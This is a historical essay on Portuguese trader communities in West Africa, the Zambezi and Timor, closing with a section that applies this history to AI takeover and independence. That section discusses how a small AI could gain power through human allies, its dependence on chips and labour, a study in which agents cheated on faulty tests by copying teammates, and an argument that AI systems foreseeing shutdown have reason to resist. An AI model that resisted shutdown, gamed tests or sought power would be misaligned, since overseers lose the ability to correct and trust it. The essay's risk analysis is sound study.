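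Ziguinchor later passed to France and is now in Senegal. The Casamance still had a recognisable "Portuguese" population in the early twentieth century. *Education et identité des « Portugais » en Casamance XIXè-début XXè* covers this population.

By then their old hosts, the Banhun, were disappearing as a separate people. The Balanta drove them from land east of Ziguinchor in the eighteenth or early nineteenth century. People in several Diola villages north of the river remember the Banhun as the first inhabitants, and many families there still have Banhun surnames. Traders' descendants who had become Banhun may therefore have later become Diola, which would make them almost impossible to trace.

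Cacheu and Bissau remained Portuguese posts, and their Christian communities survived into the colonial period. Portuguese authority there had often been weak, and in the nineteenth century a local man, Honório Pereira Barreto, governed the settlements. When Portugal finally conquered the surrounding country, these communities came under a much stronger colonial state. People also kept arriving from Cape Verde. Newitt mentions seasonal farmers and refugees from drought, and regrets that Mark says so little about them.

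In Sierra Leone the descendants of the Portuguese disappeared as a separate group, though some of them became chiefs. In 1821 Pa Antonio ruled a village near Port Loko. He wore a brass crucifix round his neck and claimed Portuguese descent. He had authority over only a small area, but he was a chief in his own right, and nothing suggests that his people were anything other than African.

The communities lasted longest where Portugal kept a post, even a weak one. A post could give them a priest, minor official positions and a reason to keep calling themselves Portuguese. But Portugal may also have kept these posts because they already had a large Christian population willing to live under its flag, so the communities' survival does not prove that the garrisons preserved them.

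### Creole in Guinea-Bissau

Guinea-Bissau became independent in 1974, after a long war. In *A creole nation* (2018), Kohl examines how Creole culture and identity contributed to the country's strong sense of nationhood. He carried out 133 interviews, most of them in towns with a history as trading settlements, including Cacheu, Farim, Geba and Ziguinchor.

The clearest survival is the Creole language, or Kriol, which was once spoken only in the coastal trading towns and is now the national language. Havik's book review *Christoph Kohl. A Creole Nation* (2019) describes two other urban customs that spread in a similar way. The *manjuandadis*, associations that grew out of age groups and Christian confraternities, became a means of mobilising people after independence. Carnival, which has European religious origins, was centred on Bissau before other parts of the country took it up in their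 own ways.

Kohl also describes the Kriston di Geba, a Christian group that has become something like an ethnic group. They played a key part in forming and spreading Creole. The *kriston* of earlier centuries included many grumetes, so the longest-lasting Creole community may owe more to the traders' employees and neighbours than to merchant families such as the Vazes.

Havik objects to Kohl's use of "creoles" for one layer of society, since the term is poorly defined and in Cape Verde applies to the whole population. He prefers to call Guinea-Bissau a "creolized nation". His term fits the present better, because a person can speak Creole every day, join in carnival and still be Papel.

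### What DNA can show

In *Y-chromosomal diversity in the population of Guinea-Bissau* (2007), Rosa, Ornelas and colleagues examined the Y chromosomes of 282 men. A father passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, so a lançado's could still be recognisable in a man descended from him through an unbroken line of sons. Only two of the men (0.7 per cent), one Fula and one Bijago, had a lineage typical of western Europe. The researchers thought it more likely that this lineage arrived during the slave-trade period than that it came across the Sahara from North Africa, because none of the men had certain other lineages that are very common there.

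This does not mean that few lançados had children. João Ferreira's daughter by his Fula wife could not have inherited his Y chromosome, so she could not have passed it on to any descendants. A man's family tree has 1,024 places ten generations back, and his Y chromosome traces only one of them. The researchers also grouped the men by ethnic affiliation and did not list Creoles or Kriston separately, although these groups are the most likely to include the traders' descendants. A survey of the old families of Cacheu and Geba might give a very different result.

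European ancestry is far more common in Cape Verde. Beleza, Campos and colleagues (2012), in *The Admixture Structure and Genetic Variation of the Archipelago of Cape Verde*, estimated that 646 islanders had on average 57 per cent West African ancestry and 43 per cent European. Among 431 men, 42.7 per cent had the Y-chromosome lineage most common in Europe. African ancestry was higher on the X chromosome, which reflects female ancestors more than male ones because women have two copies and men only one. This confirms that the islands' mixed population came mainly from European men and African women.

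A later study, *A genetic and linguistic analysis of the admixture histories of the islands* (2023), by Laurent, Szpiech and colleagues, included 225 people born on the islands. Their African ancestry averaged 59 per cent, close to the earlier result, but varied from 48 per cent on Fogo to 71 per cent on Santiago.

The contrast between Cape Verde and the mainland is partly due to how many people already lived in each place. Cape Verde was uninhabited, so the first settlers and the people they enslaved became the ancestors of a new society. On the mainland, a few hundred traders had children among peoples who were already numerous, and most of these children's descendants also married Africans.

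None of these percentages measures identity. A fostered baby raised as a Portuguese Christian in Bissau had no European ancestry to pass on. The two men in Guinea-Bissau with European lineages belonged to the Fula and Bijago samples. People on Santiago have much less European ancestry on average than people on Fogo, but both groups are Cape Verdean and speak Creole.

### How far did the traders change the coast?

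Historians also disagree about how far the traders changed the societies around them. Creolisation, the formation of mixed cultural communities, is central to Toby Green's account of the slave trade before 1589. He uses it to explain how coastal societies responded to the trade, and argues that older African and European social patterns shaped the result.

A few hundred traders, in ports that were often days apart, could hardly have made every people between the Gambia and Sierra Leone creole. Andrade reported only a hundred or so whites at Guinala, one of the largest settlements. Most Balanta and many Diola would not let the traders in.

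The traders may have joined a process of creolisation that was already under way. Havik notes that the anthropologist Wilson Trajano Filho dates creolisation in Guinea-Bissau and the lower Casamance from the 1300s, more than a century before the Portuguese came. The Mandinga certainly influenced their neighbours strongly. One branch of the Balanta, for example, modelled itself on them and took the Mandinga surname Mané. Rodney thinks this change took centuries, although Europeans first noticed the group in the late nineteenth century.

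If this mixing began before the traders arrived, that would explain why coastal societies could accommodate them so readily, but it would also mean the traders were less responsible for it. If creolisation includes every people that borrowed names and customs from a neighbour, the concept no longer explains what was unusual about Cacheu.

The traders also seem to have influenced trade and warfare over a wider area than they influenced culture. A few buyers with access to ships could encourage raids far beyond their own towns. The Bijago raided much of the coast for captives to sell at Cacheu, but neither they nor the people who built palisades against them became Creole as a result. The history of the Creole language suggests that the traders' cultural influence was narrow for a long time. Creole remained the language of the trading towns for centuries, and by the time it became a national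 language, most of the old trading communities outside Guinea-Bissau had disappeared.

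## Other Portuguese settlers outside crown control

Private Portuguese traders and soldiers also settled outside crown control in south-east Africa and eastern Indonesia. Like the lançados, they married locally, lived by trade and honoured the king of Portugal while ignoring many of his orders. But in both regions some of them became rulers, which hardly any lançado did before the eighteenth century.

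### The estate holders of the Zambezi

The *prazos* were grants of crown land along the Zambezi river, mostly in what is now Mozambique. Their holders were called *prazeiros*. According to Newitt's *The Portuguese on the Zambezi* (1969), adventurers often obtained land from African chiefs in return for help in local wars, then asked the crown for a title. Such titles became common in the seventeenth century. A prazeiro therefore started out much as a lançado did, with an African ruler's permission. But he could offer soldiers as well as goods, and he received land with people on it, which the lançados' hosts refused to give.

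Newitt, in *The portuguese muzungos and the Zambesi wars*, calls this community the *muzungos*, from a word that many peoples of the region use for white people. It included merchants born in Europe or India, deserters, convicts, Chinese, coastal Muslims and people of entirely African descent. In the 1760s António Pinto de Miranda described the leading families. Twenty of their heads were Portuguese, eleven Indian, seven of mixed descent and one Chinese. Newitt counts 29 marriages in this account, 13 of them between a Portuguese and a person of mixed descent. None involved a partner described simply as African.

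Many lançados married into their hosts' families for protection, but a man with his own army had less need to do so. The list of marriages does not include all the immigrants' relationships with women. Few of the men brought wives, and few of those who did were faithful to one woman. Newitt thinks the African women of these households influenced their children's way of thinking more with each generation.

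The armies consisted of slaves known as *chicunda*. Estate holders captured some in war and bought others, but men who had left or lost their own communities also entered their service. A successful chicunda could buy slaves himself and become a headman or a war leader. On several of the larger estates these forces often numbered more than a thousand, according to the historian Isaacman, while weaker estate holders could raise only a fraction of that. The Portuguese government on the river had no other significant force, so it depended on the estate holders it was supposed to govern.

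The free peasants on an estate kept their own chiefs. The estate holder, or prazeiro, took tribute from them, oversaw the appointment of headmen, acted as the final judge and performed certain rituals. Newitt finds that the most successful prazeiros were those who behaved like chiefs. Unlike a lançado, who had to answer charges in his host's court, a prazeiro presided over his own court.

The estate holders still valued their connection with Portugal. Governors gave them titles and offices, priests baptised their children, and ships brought guns and trade goods. Newitt says much more about these benefits than about what the estate holders called themselves. Baptism admitted them to Portuguese society even if they had no European ancestors. Newitt names only one leading muzungo in the nineteenth-century wars who is known to have had any.

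### From estates to states

Early in the nineteenth century, famine, the growth of the slave trade and raids by the Ngoni, a people from further south, drove away many of the smaller families, leaving a few powerful ones. Portugal then turned against the slave trade under British pressure. The remaining families depended on that trade, so they had less reason to value their connection to Portugal.

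The Pereiras, who dominated the country north of the river, never held a prazo. Pedro Pereira, known as Choutama, received a chiefdom from an African paramount chief and built up the state of Macanga, near the Portuguese capital at Tete. When he died in 1849, Macanga had a near monopoly on the trade routes to the northern interior.

Rulers like Choutama had to share power with their relatives and their chicunda captains, who sometimes deposed them. Spirit mediums and the keepers of dead rulers' graves also had influence. Manuel António de Sousa, who built the largest of these states, had about ninety wives and stationed them around his territory to limit the power of his captains.

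The centre of each state was an *aringa*, a stockade of green stakes that took root and grew into a wall of living trees. An aringa could be a mile around and contain the huts of hundreds of followers. Most stood near a river, often with farmland around them, so they were probably easier to supply than the traders' stockade at Cacheu. Portuguese forces failed in about a dozen attempts to storm aringas. Newitt knows of only one that fell to military action, Massangano, in November 1888. It belonged to the da Cruz family, who had defeated four expeditions between 1867 and 1875.

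Historians call the fighting between 1840 and 1902 the Zambezi Wars. Rival muzungos fought one another, and one of them usually claimed to be fighting for the government, so the two sides were seldom simply Portuguese and African. Sousa built much of his army by helping Portugal against the da Cruz family. He died in battle in 1892, and in 1902 a Ngoni force crushed the last Pereira chief. Some lesser families kept their position longer by renting estates from commercial companies and collecting the taxes, but they lost it after the First World War.

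### The Topasses of Timor and Flores

The Topasses were a Catholic people of mixed origins in what is now eastern Indonesia. In 1562 the Portuguese built a fort on the island of Solor, where traders brought sandalwood from Timor to sell in China and India. The Dutch captured the fort in 1613. According to Andaya, in *The Edges of Empire*, its garrison then had about 450 men of mixed descent and 80 whites, many of whom were away on Timor. After that, the community's main base was Larantuka, on the island of Flores. In the late 1650s many of its members crossed to Lifau, on the north coast of Timor.

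Scholars disagree about where the name comes from. Andaya derives it from the Hindustani *topi*, "hat", because the Portuguese called these people "the hat people". Hägerdal (2007), in *Colonial or indigenous rule?*, prefers to derive it from an Indian word for an interpreter. Lang thinks *tangomão* also meant "interpreter".

Neither of the two families who led the Topasses was Portuguese by descent. The Hornays descended from Jan de Hornay, a commander of the Dutch fort on Solor who deserted to Larantuka in 1629. The da Costas descended from Matheus da Costa, whose people came from Luzon in the Philippines. Hägerdal's *Lords of the land, lords of the sea* (2012) quotes a Dutch report of 1659 that counted about 300 "Portuguese" on Timor. They included twenty Dutch deserters and a few whites and people of mixed descent, but the report described most of them as "blacks with shotguns".

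Andaya maintains that local people who became Christians did not count as Topasses, since on Solor they had their own leader and church. The Dutch report suggests that soldiers were an exception. An islander could apparently become a Topass if he was baptised, learned some Portuguese, dressed as a European and carried a gun. Converts who stayed in their villages probably remained a separate group.

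This makes the Topasses hard to count. In 1729 the Dutch put their number at 40,000 across the islands, a figure that probably includes many Christian villagers. Forty years earlier a Dutch official had estimated about 10,000 native Catholics on Timor, and no more than 30 white Portuguese in Lifau and Larantuka together.

### Companies of thirty men

The Dutch East India Company fought the Topasses and their Timorese allies in 1655, 1656 and 1657, and lost every time. After these victories the Topasses controlled much of western Timor with very few men. According to a 1659 report, they kept thirty men in one kingdom, forty in another, and only a priest in a third. If a king rebelled, the Topass leader sent other kings' warriors against him and let them share the plunder.

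Andaya argues that the Timorese saw victory over the Dutch as proof of sacred power. His later article, *The 'informal Portuguese empire' and the Topasses in the Solor archipelago* (2010), also stresses that the Topasses had access to both Catholic and Timorese sources of spiritual authority. That access may well have impressed their allies, but the prospect of plunder would also have been a good reason to follow them.

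The leading families married into the royal houses of Timor. Matheus da Costa married a princess of Amanuban. As Hägerdal explains, Timorese custom required him to support her relatives, and in return he had a base from which to fight his rivals. After about 1700 the Hornays and da Costas also married each other.

António Hornay, who was Jan's son according to Hägerdal, led the Topasses from 1673 until his death in 1693. Nobody at Lifau could sell sandalwood without his approval. Buyers came from Macao, Siam and the Dutch settlements. In 1681 the Dutch company's agent, Willem van Couwenhoven, waited there for almost three months in a hut with holes in the roof. Another Dutchman, trading on his own account without a proper permit, brought musicians ashore to play chamber music for Hornay and then sold large amounts of cheap cloth. When the two Dutchmen quarrelled, Hornay told them that the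 anchorage was free to everyone.

José Lopez made much the same promise in Sierra Leone half a century later. Both men needed foreign ships. Hornay could keep those ships waiting, unlike the merchants of Cacheu, who usually had to wait for a ship.

### Loyal to the king but not to his governors

The Topasses called themselves Portuguese. The English traveller William Dampier, who visited Timor in 1699, found them "ambitious to be called Portugueze". He added that they acknowledged the king of Portugal in words but would not accept any officer the king sent. The Timorese called them *kase metan*, "black foreigners", although by then many had been born in the islands.

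António Hornay was careful to stay on good terms with the Portuguese authorities. He sent gifts of sandalwood to the viceroy in Goa, the capital of Portuguese Asia, and promised to leave his possessions to the crown. But when João Antunes Portugal arrived with a royal commission to replace him, Hornay refused to let him land at Larantuka or to give him provisions, according to Andaya. In 1690 the viceroy accepted the situation and gave Hornay a higher title.

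In 1702 António Coelho Guerreiro became the first governor to establish himself at Lifau. He sent a force to Larantuka against Domingos da Costa, Matheus's son. Da Costa defeated the force and then besieged Guerreiro, who accused the Dutch of selling food and arms to the Topasses while refusing to supply him. In 1704 Guerreiro left in disguise under the name Alexander Pinto. His successors tried a compromise, and in 1708 da Costa became second-in-command to the governor. The crown had made a similar bargain after the revolt at Cacheu.

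The Topasses tried to drive the Dutch off Timor in 1749. They brought about 2,800 men with guns and troops from allied kingdoms, but the Dutch and their Timorese allies defeated them at Penfui and killed their leader, Gaspar da Costa. The Portuguese governor at Lifau reportedly thought da Costa deserved it. The Topasses were still strong enough to expel a governor in 1769. But by the end of the century, the Hornays and da Costas were little more than petty kings of Oecusse, a small territory around Lifau.

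The Topasses at Larantuka disappear from the records as a separate community after the 1760s, though the town remained strongly Catholic. Hägerdal suggests that by then they may not have differed much from the local elite. The local ruler was also Catholic, so religion no longer set the Topasses apart from him.

### West Africans in Brazzaville

Strangers can also remain separate for generations without ruling anyone. In *The Stranger's Code*, Whitehouse (2013) studied West African traders in Brazzaville, the capital of the Republic of Congo. Most were from families in Mali, Guinea and Senegal. He spent fifteen months in Mali and Congo between 2002 and 2006. He and a Malian assistant interviewed more than 160 migrants, descendants of migrants and people who had returned home, and he surveyed 279 Congolese university students.

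West Africans have lived in Brazzaville since France founded it in the early 1880s. They came as soldiers and skilled workers for the French, and many stayed to trade. In 1899 they owned three of the town's six shops. Their descendants who grow up in Congo have Congolese citizenship, but most Congolese still regard them as foreigners, and many of the descendants see themselves that way too. One granddaughter of Malian immigrants told Whitehouse that she was "100 per cent Malian", though she had never been to Mali.

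Whitehouse found that both sides expected strangers to follow four unwritten rules. Strangers should stay out of politics, not show off their wealth, not try to convert Congolese to Islam, and not protest when someone violates their rights. In 2005 Congolese television broadcast the trial of senior officials over the disappearance of hundreds of refugees. A Malian who worked in an electronics shop would not discuss the case with customers because he suspected that some were officials trying to trap him.

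An old trader named Jakaliya had paid the government a large deposit, which it was supposed to return when he closed his business. He wanted to go home to Mali but could not afford to. He never asked for the money because other West Africans had told him he would not get it. A ministry employee confirmed that hardly any West Africans applied for their deposits. Whitehouse calls such losses "stranger penalties", and they resemble the fines and presents the lançados complained about. The lançados protested more, perhaps because they could threaten to take their trade to another king.

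When a policeman killed one of the West Africans in December 2005, they closed their businesses for three days in protest. In general, though, Whitehouse argues that the rules depended on the strangers' co-operation. Many believed that a person could have full rights only in his own country, and they were more observant Muslims in Brazzaville than people back home. They also sent children to relatives in West Africa. Because new migrants kept arriving, only a minority had grandparents who had settled in Congo, and it is uncertain how long the community would remain separate without new arrivals.

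### Comparing the four groups

| | Upper Guinea Coast | Zambezi | Timor and Flores | Brazzaville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed followers | Few before the eighteenth century | Slave armies, some of over a thousand men | Men with guns, and allied Timorese troops | None |
| Outside link | Ships of several nations | Portuguese titles, guns and goods; the slave trade | Sandalwood buyers from Macao, Siam and the Dutch settlements | Relatives in West Africa and new migrants |
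| Religion | Mostly Catholic, some Jewish, often with local rites | Catholic baptism, with chiefs' rituals | Catholic, like some local rulers | Muslim, in a mainly Christian country |
| Hosts and strangers' children | Often admitted them, especially where descent ran through mothers | Some settler families became ruling houses | Royal houses married into the leading families | Citizenship, but seldom acceptance |
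| Political position | Mostly under African rulers | Independent states in the nineteenth century | Dominant on much of Timor from the 1650s to 1749 | No political power |
| Name | "Portuguese" | *Muzungo* in Newitt's account | "Portuguese" | Malian, Senegalese and so on |

All four groups kept a separate identity for generations, so the West African outcome was typical in that respect. Living under local rulers was less typical, at least among the Portuguese. The groups that became independent were those with armed followers. Upper Guinea fits this pattern because José Lopez and James Cleveland, who had armed followers, could overrule African kings, while the richest merchants of Cacheu could not.

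This gives some support to Rodney's view that the lançados failed to become independent because they lacked force. They probably lacked it partly because most of them had no land to start with. A prazeiro's peasants paid him tribute, which helped him keep an army, and his army could then win him more land. The Topasses managed without large estates because the kings of Timor supplied most of their troops, and their leaders could share the gains from sandalwood with these kings.

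The muzungos and the Topasses had armed followers but still needed imported guns and foreign buyers. Their strength also made them a target. Portugal sent one army after another against the da Cruz, while it offered most of the Cacheu rebels a pardon.

A group's separate name is more closely associated with outside links than with armed followers. All four groups had outside links, and on the Gambia the name "Portuguese" disappeared after its users lost their place in overseas trade. Armed followers do not seem necessary, since the Brazzaville traders had none. A distinct religion probably helps a group keep its name, but only if its neighbours do not share that religion, as the Topasses of Larantuka found.

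Settlers' descendants can also keep their old identity because their hosts exclude them. In Brazzaville, the descendants of West Africans had little to gain by giving up theirs, because few Congolese would have accepted them as Congolese. But exclusion is not necessary, since the Papel accepted traders' children as relatives and many of these children still called themselves Portuguese.

Four groups are too few to establish any of this firmly. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and the Zambezi and Timor have almost the same combination. The three Portuguese groups also belonged to one empire, so they are not fully independent examples. Historians have studied these groups because they kept a name or fought wars that officials recorded, so the sample is not random.

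It is especially uncertain whether Whitehouse's findings from Brazzaville apply to the sixteenth century. He does not claim that the West Africans he studied are typical, and he thinks colonial rule and later politics made African societies less willing to absorb strangers. Earlier rulers often measured their power by how many followers they had, so a Papel or Biafada noble, unlike a Congolese politician today, had a reason to welcome a trader's sons.

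The most useful addition would be a group of settlers who had an army but no overseas trade. Their history would show whether armed followers could preserve a group's independence, or even its name, after the ships stopped coming.

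## What the history suggests about AI systems seeking independence

Writers on AI risk have also looked to European expansion for precedents, but they have mostly chosen conquerors. They want to know whether an AI system that turned against its developers could take over a world that was much stronger at the start.

### Three conquerors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that AI systems might be able to take over human societies, because small groups of men have done something similar. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he ruled the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had captured a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Their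 technology was better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly. They also fought rivals on their own side, and Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived.

Kokotajlo credits the invaders' success to technology and diplomatic skill, which he thinks they had learned from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, could have taken Mexico. His later *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. An AI system might also gain power through people who followed its advice, without any miraculous new weapon.

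Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, considers whether he picked cases that suited him. He thinks not, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. But they did fail on the Upper Guinea Coast, where the Bijago destroyed a Portuguese expedition at about the time Pizarro reached the Incas.

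*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical analogies for AI risk, lists Portugal's fortified trading posts in Africa among its examples of a small power forcing terms on larger ones. Cacheu does not fit, since the traders there still depended on the Papel after building their fort. The catalogue also concludes from Pizarro's success that a small force needs to capture only a few levers of power. This may explain why Peru and this part of West Africa turned out so differently. Pizarro could give orders to millions of people through one captive emperor, while the Bijago had no king and a Papel king ruled only a small area. If so, an AI system's chances of taking control would depend partly on how much of human society could be run from a few places.

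Some readers told Kokotajlo that epidemics did more than skill to defeat the American empires. He added a qualification about "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests. On the Upper Guinea Coast, disease killed many newcomers and the Portuguese conquered very little, which fits the readers' argument. But no epidemic helped Afonso win his ports, so disease cannot be the whole explanation.

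Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible, and failures on one coast do not refute that. But those failures are relevant to estimating how often a small group succeeds.

### Support from home

An anonymous commenter on Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, objects to comparisons with European conquest. The commenter points out that the Europeans brought cannons and muskets, which would have taken them decades to make from scratch in America. A rogue AI system would start without weapons, factories or mines.

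Kokotajlo partly anticipated this objection. He notes that Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, but nothing close to their full strength. But his account supports the objection more than he allows. When the Spanish governor sent an army to arrest Cortés, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors, so even a conqueror who had disobeyed his superiors could benefit from the arrival of more armed Spaniards. In Peru, Inca rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and still could not retake their capital.

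The objection therefore holds for the conquerors, but an AI system would not have to bring everything with it if people already there were willing to supply it, which is roughly how the lançados lived. They began as outlaws and no army came to help them, so they resemble an AI system without a state behind it more closely than Cortés does, though they still relied on goods from overseas. Nobody seems to have applied their history to AI before, so neither historians nor AI researchers have had a chance to criticise the comparison.

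Some people might infer from this history that outsiders without a home society always end up absorbed, which would be reassuring if it were also true of AI systems. Others might infer that outsiders can adopt local customs and still pursue aims that harm people. A sceptic would answer that traders and AI systems are too different for either lesson to apply. We can decide by comparing what traders and AI systems each need and how they could get it.

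### Power, chips and repairs

A trader depended on a host for protection, food and water, and on ships for cloth, iron and wine. An AI system needs electricity, computer chips, someone or something to maintain them, and money to pay for everything. Its closest equivalent to a host is whoever runs the computers, because they can switch the computers off.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate when this dependence might end. Cotra, who works for METR, which evaluates AI models, calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep running and multiplying after every human had died. They would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, and build robots to do this work. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Lee did not dispute the figure, but nobody has counted, and Cotra would like someone to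 map the whole supply chain.

Recent news reports give some idea of where people are needed. *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays as labor shortage nears 157,000* (Hsiao, July 2026) reported that a lack of skilled workers could slow the construction of American chip plants and limit their output. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, October 2026) listed power supply, construction speed, immature technology and funding, in addition to chips, as constraints on new data centres. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, December 2026) reported that half of the technician jobs at these firms had been advertised for over a month. These shortages show that the industry needs people to grow, but they are weaker evidence about how long the existing machines would run if people stopped maintaining them.

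Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee thinks the chance of this within twenty years is less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

They disagree mainly about physical work. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person doing the rest on site, even if the site is a mine in Chile that needs someone for only one task. He also doubts that robots will soon match the human hand, or last for years without expensive repairs. Cotra thinks that robots are held back more by their "brains" than their bodies, and that AI is quickly improving the brains.

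Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do this work because it is so profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Lemos Coelho faced a similar problem to the one Lee describes, on a smaller scale, when his enslaved craftsmen fled to Buje.

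Even if Lee is right, an AI system that needs people does not necessarily need the company that made it. The lançados needed ships but could use ones that weren't Portuguese. An AI system with money might similarly find another company to run it.

Suppliers have power over the people who depend on them only if they can refuse to supply them. The Papel controlled the only water at Cacheu, so they could force the traders there to listen. The English, French and Spanish captains had less power over the traders because they were competing with one another. Cotra describes TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, as the bottleneck in making AI chips, so its position is closer to the Papel's. Electricity has many more sellers, so their position is closer to the captains'.

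An AI system could also rule people while it still needed them, just as the estate holders on the Zambezi ruled the peasants whose tribute they lived on. Cotra thinks AI systems might keep control of the world while people did essential physical jobs for them. She is especially concerned about a future in which AI systems need only a few thousand or a few hundred people, because a small number of willing or coerced helpers would then be enough. Lee thinks that even a society in which AI gave all the orders would need tens of millions of people, because the work is so varied and spread out. If he is right, such a society would be hard to hold together by force.

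### Copies instead of children

A local wife could teach a trader languages and introduce him to people, and her relatives would defend him. An AI system already knows the languages, and its nearest equivalent to in-laws would be people with a lasting interest in keeping it running, such as regular customers or the owners of its data centre. However, they could end the relationship more easily than a wife's brothers could.

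The more important difference is that absorption on the coast usually took more than one lifetime, because it worked mainly through the African relatives who brought up the traders' children. A man could think of himself as Portuguese until he died and still have grandchildren who were simply Papel.

West African societies absorbed the lançados mainly through their children, who had ties to their mothers' families. Copying an AI system bypasses this process. The copy has no such ties, and it has the same weights as the original, which are the numbers, set during training, that largely determine how the system responds. If the original has a harmful aim that comes from its weights, the copy will normally have it too.

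An AI system's aims could change. Developers can retrain or replace a model, and two copies can behave differently if given different information. But traders' children on the Cacheu river were absorbed into local society without anyone having to plan it, whereas a developer has to decide to retrain a model, and a system outside the developer's control might never be retrained.

Death also limited how rich a trader could become, since his host or widow usually took what he left. An AI system that did not age could keep its property indefinitely. It could also wait for a good opportunity, whereas a trader with a fever might have only a few weeks to get his goods onto a ship.

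### No Portugal to forget

A lançado arrived with a foreign language, religion and laws, so his neighbours could see how much he changed. Today's leading AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they have no separate home culture to lose, and they begin with a better knowledge of human languages and customs than most lançados ever acquired of African ones.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret in an AI system than in a trader with tattoos, because the trader had given something up to join his neighbours, while an AI system gives up nothing by being polite or describing itself as part of human society. We would learn more about its aims from what it did when those aims conflicted with the wishes of the people it worked for. Historians have to judge the lançados' motives in the same way.

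AI systems may still need to be absorbed even if training on human writing has given them some human values. That writing includes slave traders' account books as well as attacks on slavery, so we cannot infer from a system's human origins which of these values it will act on.

The lançados' history gives little reason to expect that an independent AI system would gradually become harmless. The conditions that helped settlers stay distinct also do not apply neatly to a system that was never foreign.

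### Peaceful terms and a harmful trade

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that encounters between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI) need not end in disaster. The two sides might settle into mutualism, in which both benefit, or they might avoid conflict or ignore each other. The lançados and their hosts are a fairly good example of mutualism. They quarrelled over hats, presents and dead men's goods, but both gained from the trade and they seldom went to war.

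Their arrangement was much worse for other people. The traders adopted local customs but kept pursuing profit, much of it from selling captives. The Diola whom raiders seized had no say in any agreement between a trader and his host. If we judged the relationship only by whether the newcomers and the rulers got on, we would miss the harm to captives, which was the worst thing about it.

Many of the traders' hosts also sold people, so the harmful aims were not the traders' alone. This makes the case more relevant to AI, because an AI system with willing customers could do serious harm to others without conquering anyone or hiding its purpose from the people it dealt with.

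The sceptic's objection that AI systems do not marry, die or have children is weaker here. It counts against the idea of absorption, but two parties can profit at the expense of a third without doing any of those things. The history of the lançados shows only that such an arrangement can last for centuries, not how likely an AI system is to want one.

### Agents that copy their teammates

Experiments with current AI systems show that their behaviour can change with the other agents around them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or submit failing code, but it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

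Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the record did not show whether a solution had been accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, as did 2 per cent of the rest.

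The agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission to do the same. Vaid found that they copied the same cheat far more often when the record labelled it "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", which supports this explanation. But the record also showed them code that worked, and many agents copied a cheat even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Some may have learned from their teammates how to cheat, rather than that cheating was acceptable.

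The effect was not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, a single warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 cases to 18, but a warning helped much less once the record contained an accepted cheat.

Vaid's agents changed their behaviour to suit whoever they were with, much as La Courbe thought the traders changed their prayers. How an AI system acts alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it will act in a group. But the agents' weights stayed the same, so the change in behaviour is not evidence that they had acquired lasting new aims.

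The change often did not last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other agents. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. A trader who had spent ten years among the Biafada could not start afresh in this way. AI systems that keep long memories might be more like him, but Vaid did not test that. The agents' companions were also other AI agents rather than people.

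### Contracts and property

African rulers let the lançados make enforceable bargains, and some legal scholars want to do the same for AI systems. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations, which are also not human, can already do all of this.

Salib and Goldstein begin with the present law, under which AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. A company that finds its system has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or change it. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act against it first. They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if they lived in peace, but each does best by attacking, whatever the other does.

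A right not to be switched off would not solve the problem by itself, they argue, because people could not credibly promise to respect it forever. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Small contracts could work, because each side would gain more from years of trade than from destroying its partner. People might offer computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, for example, and then make another bargain.

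Something like this protected the lançados, and it probably helps explain why King Manuel's 1518 plan to have African rulers remove them failed. But trade did not always lead to good treatment. The Banhun of Buguendo wanted the traders' business and still mistreated them, so the traders' best protection was being able to move to another ruler's port.

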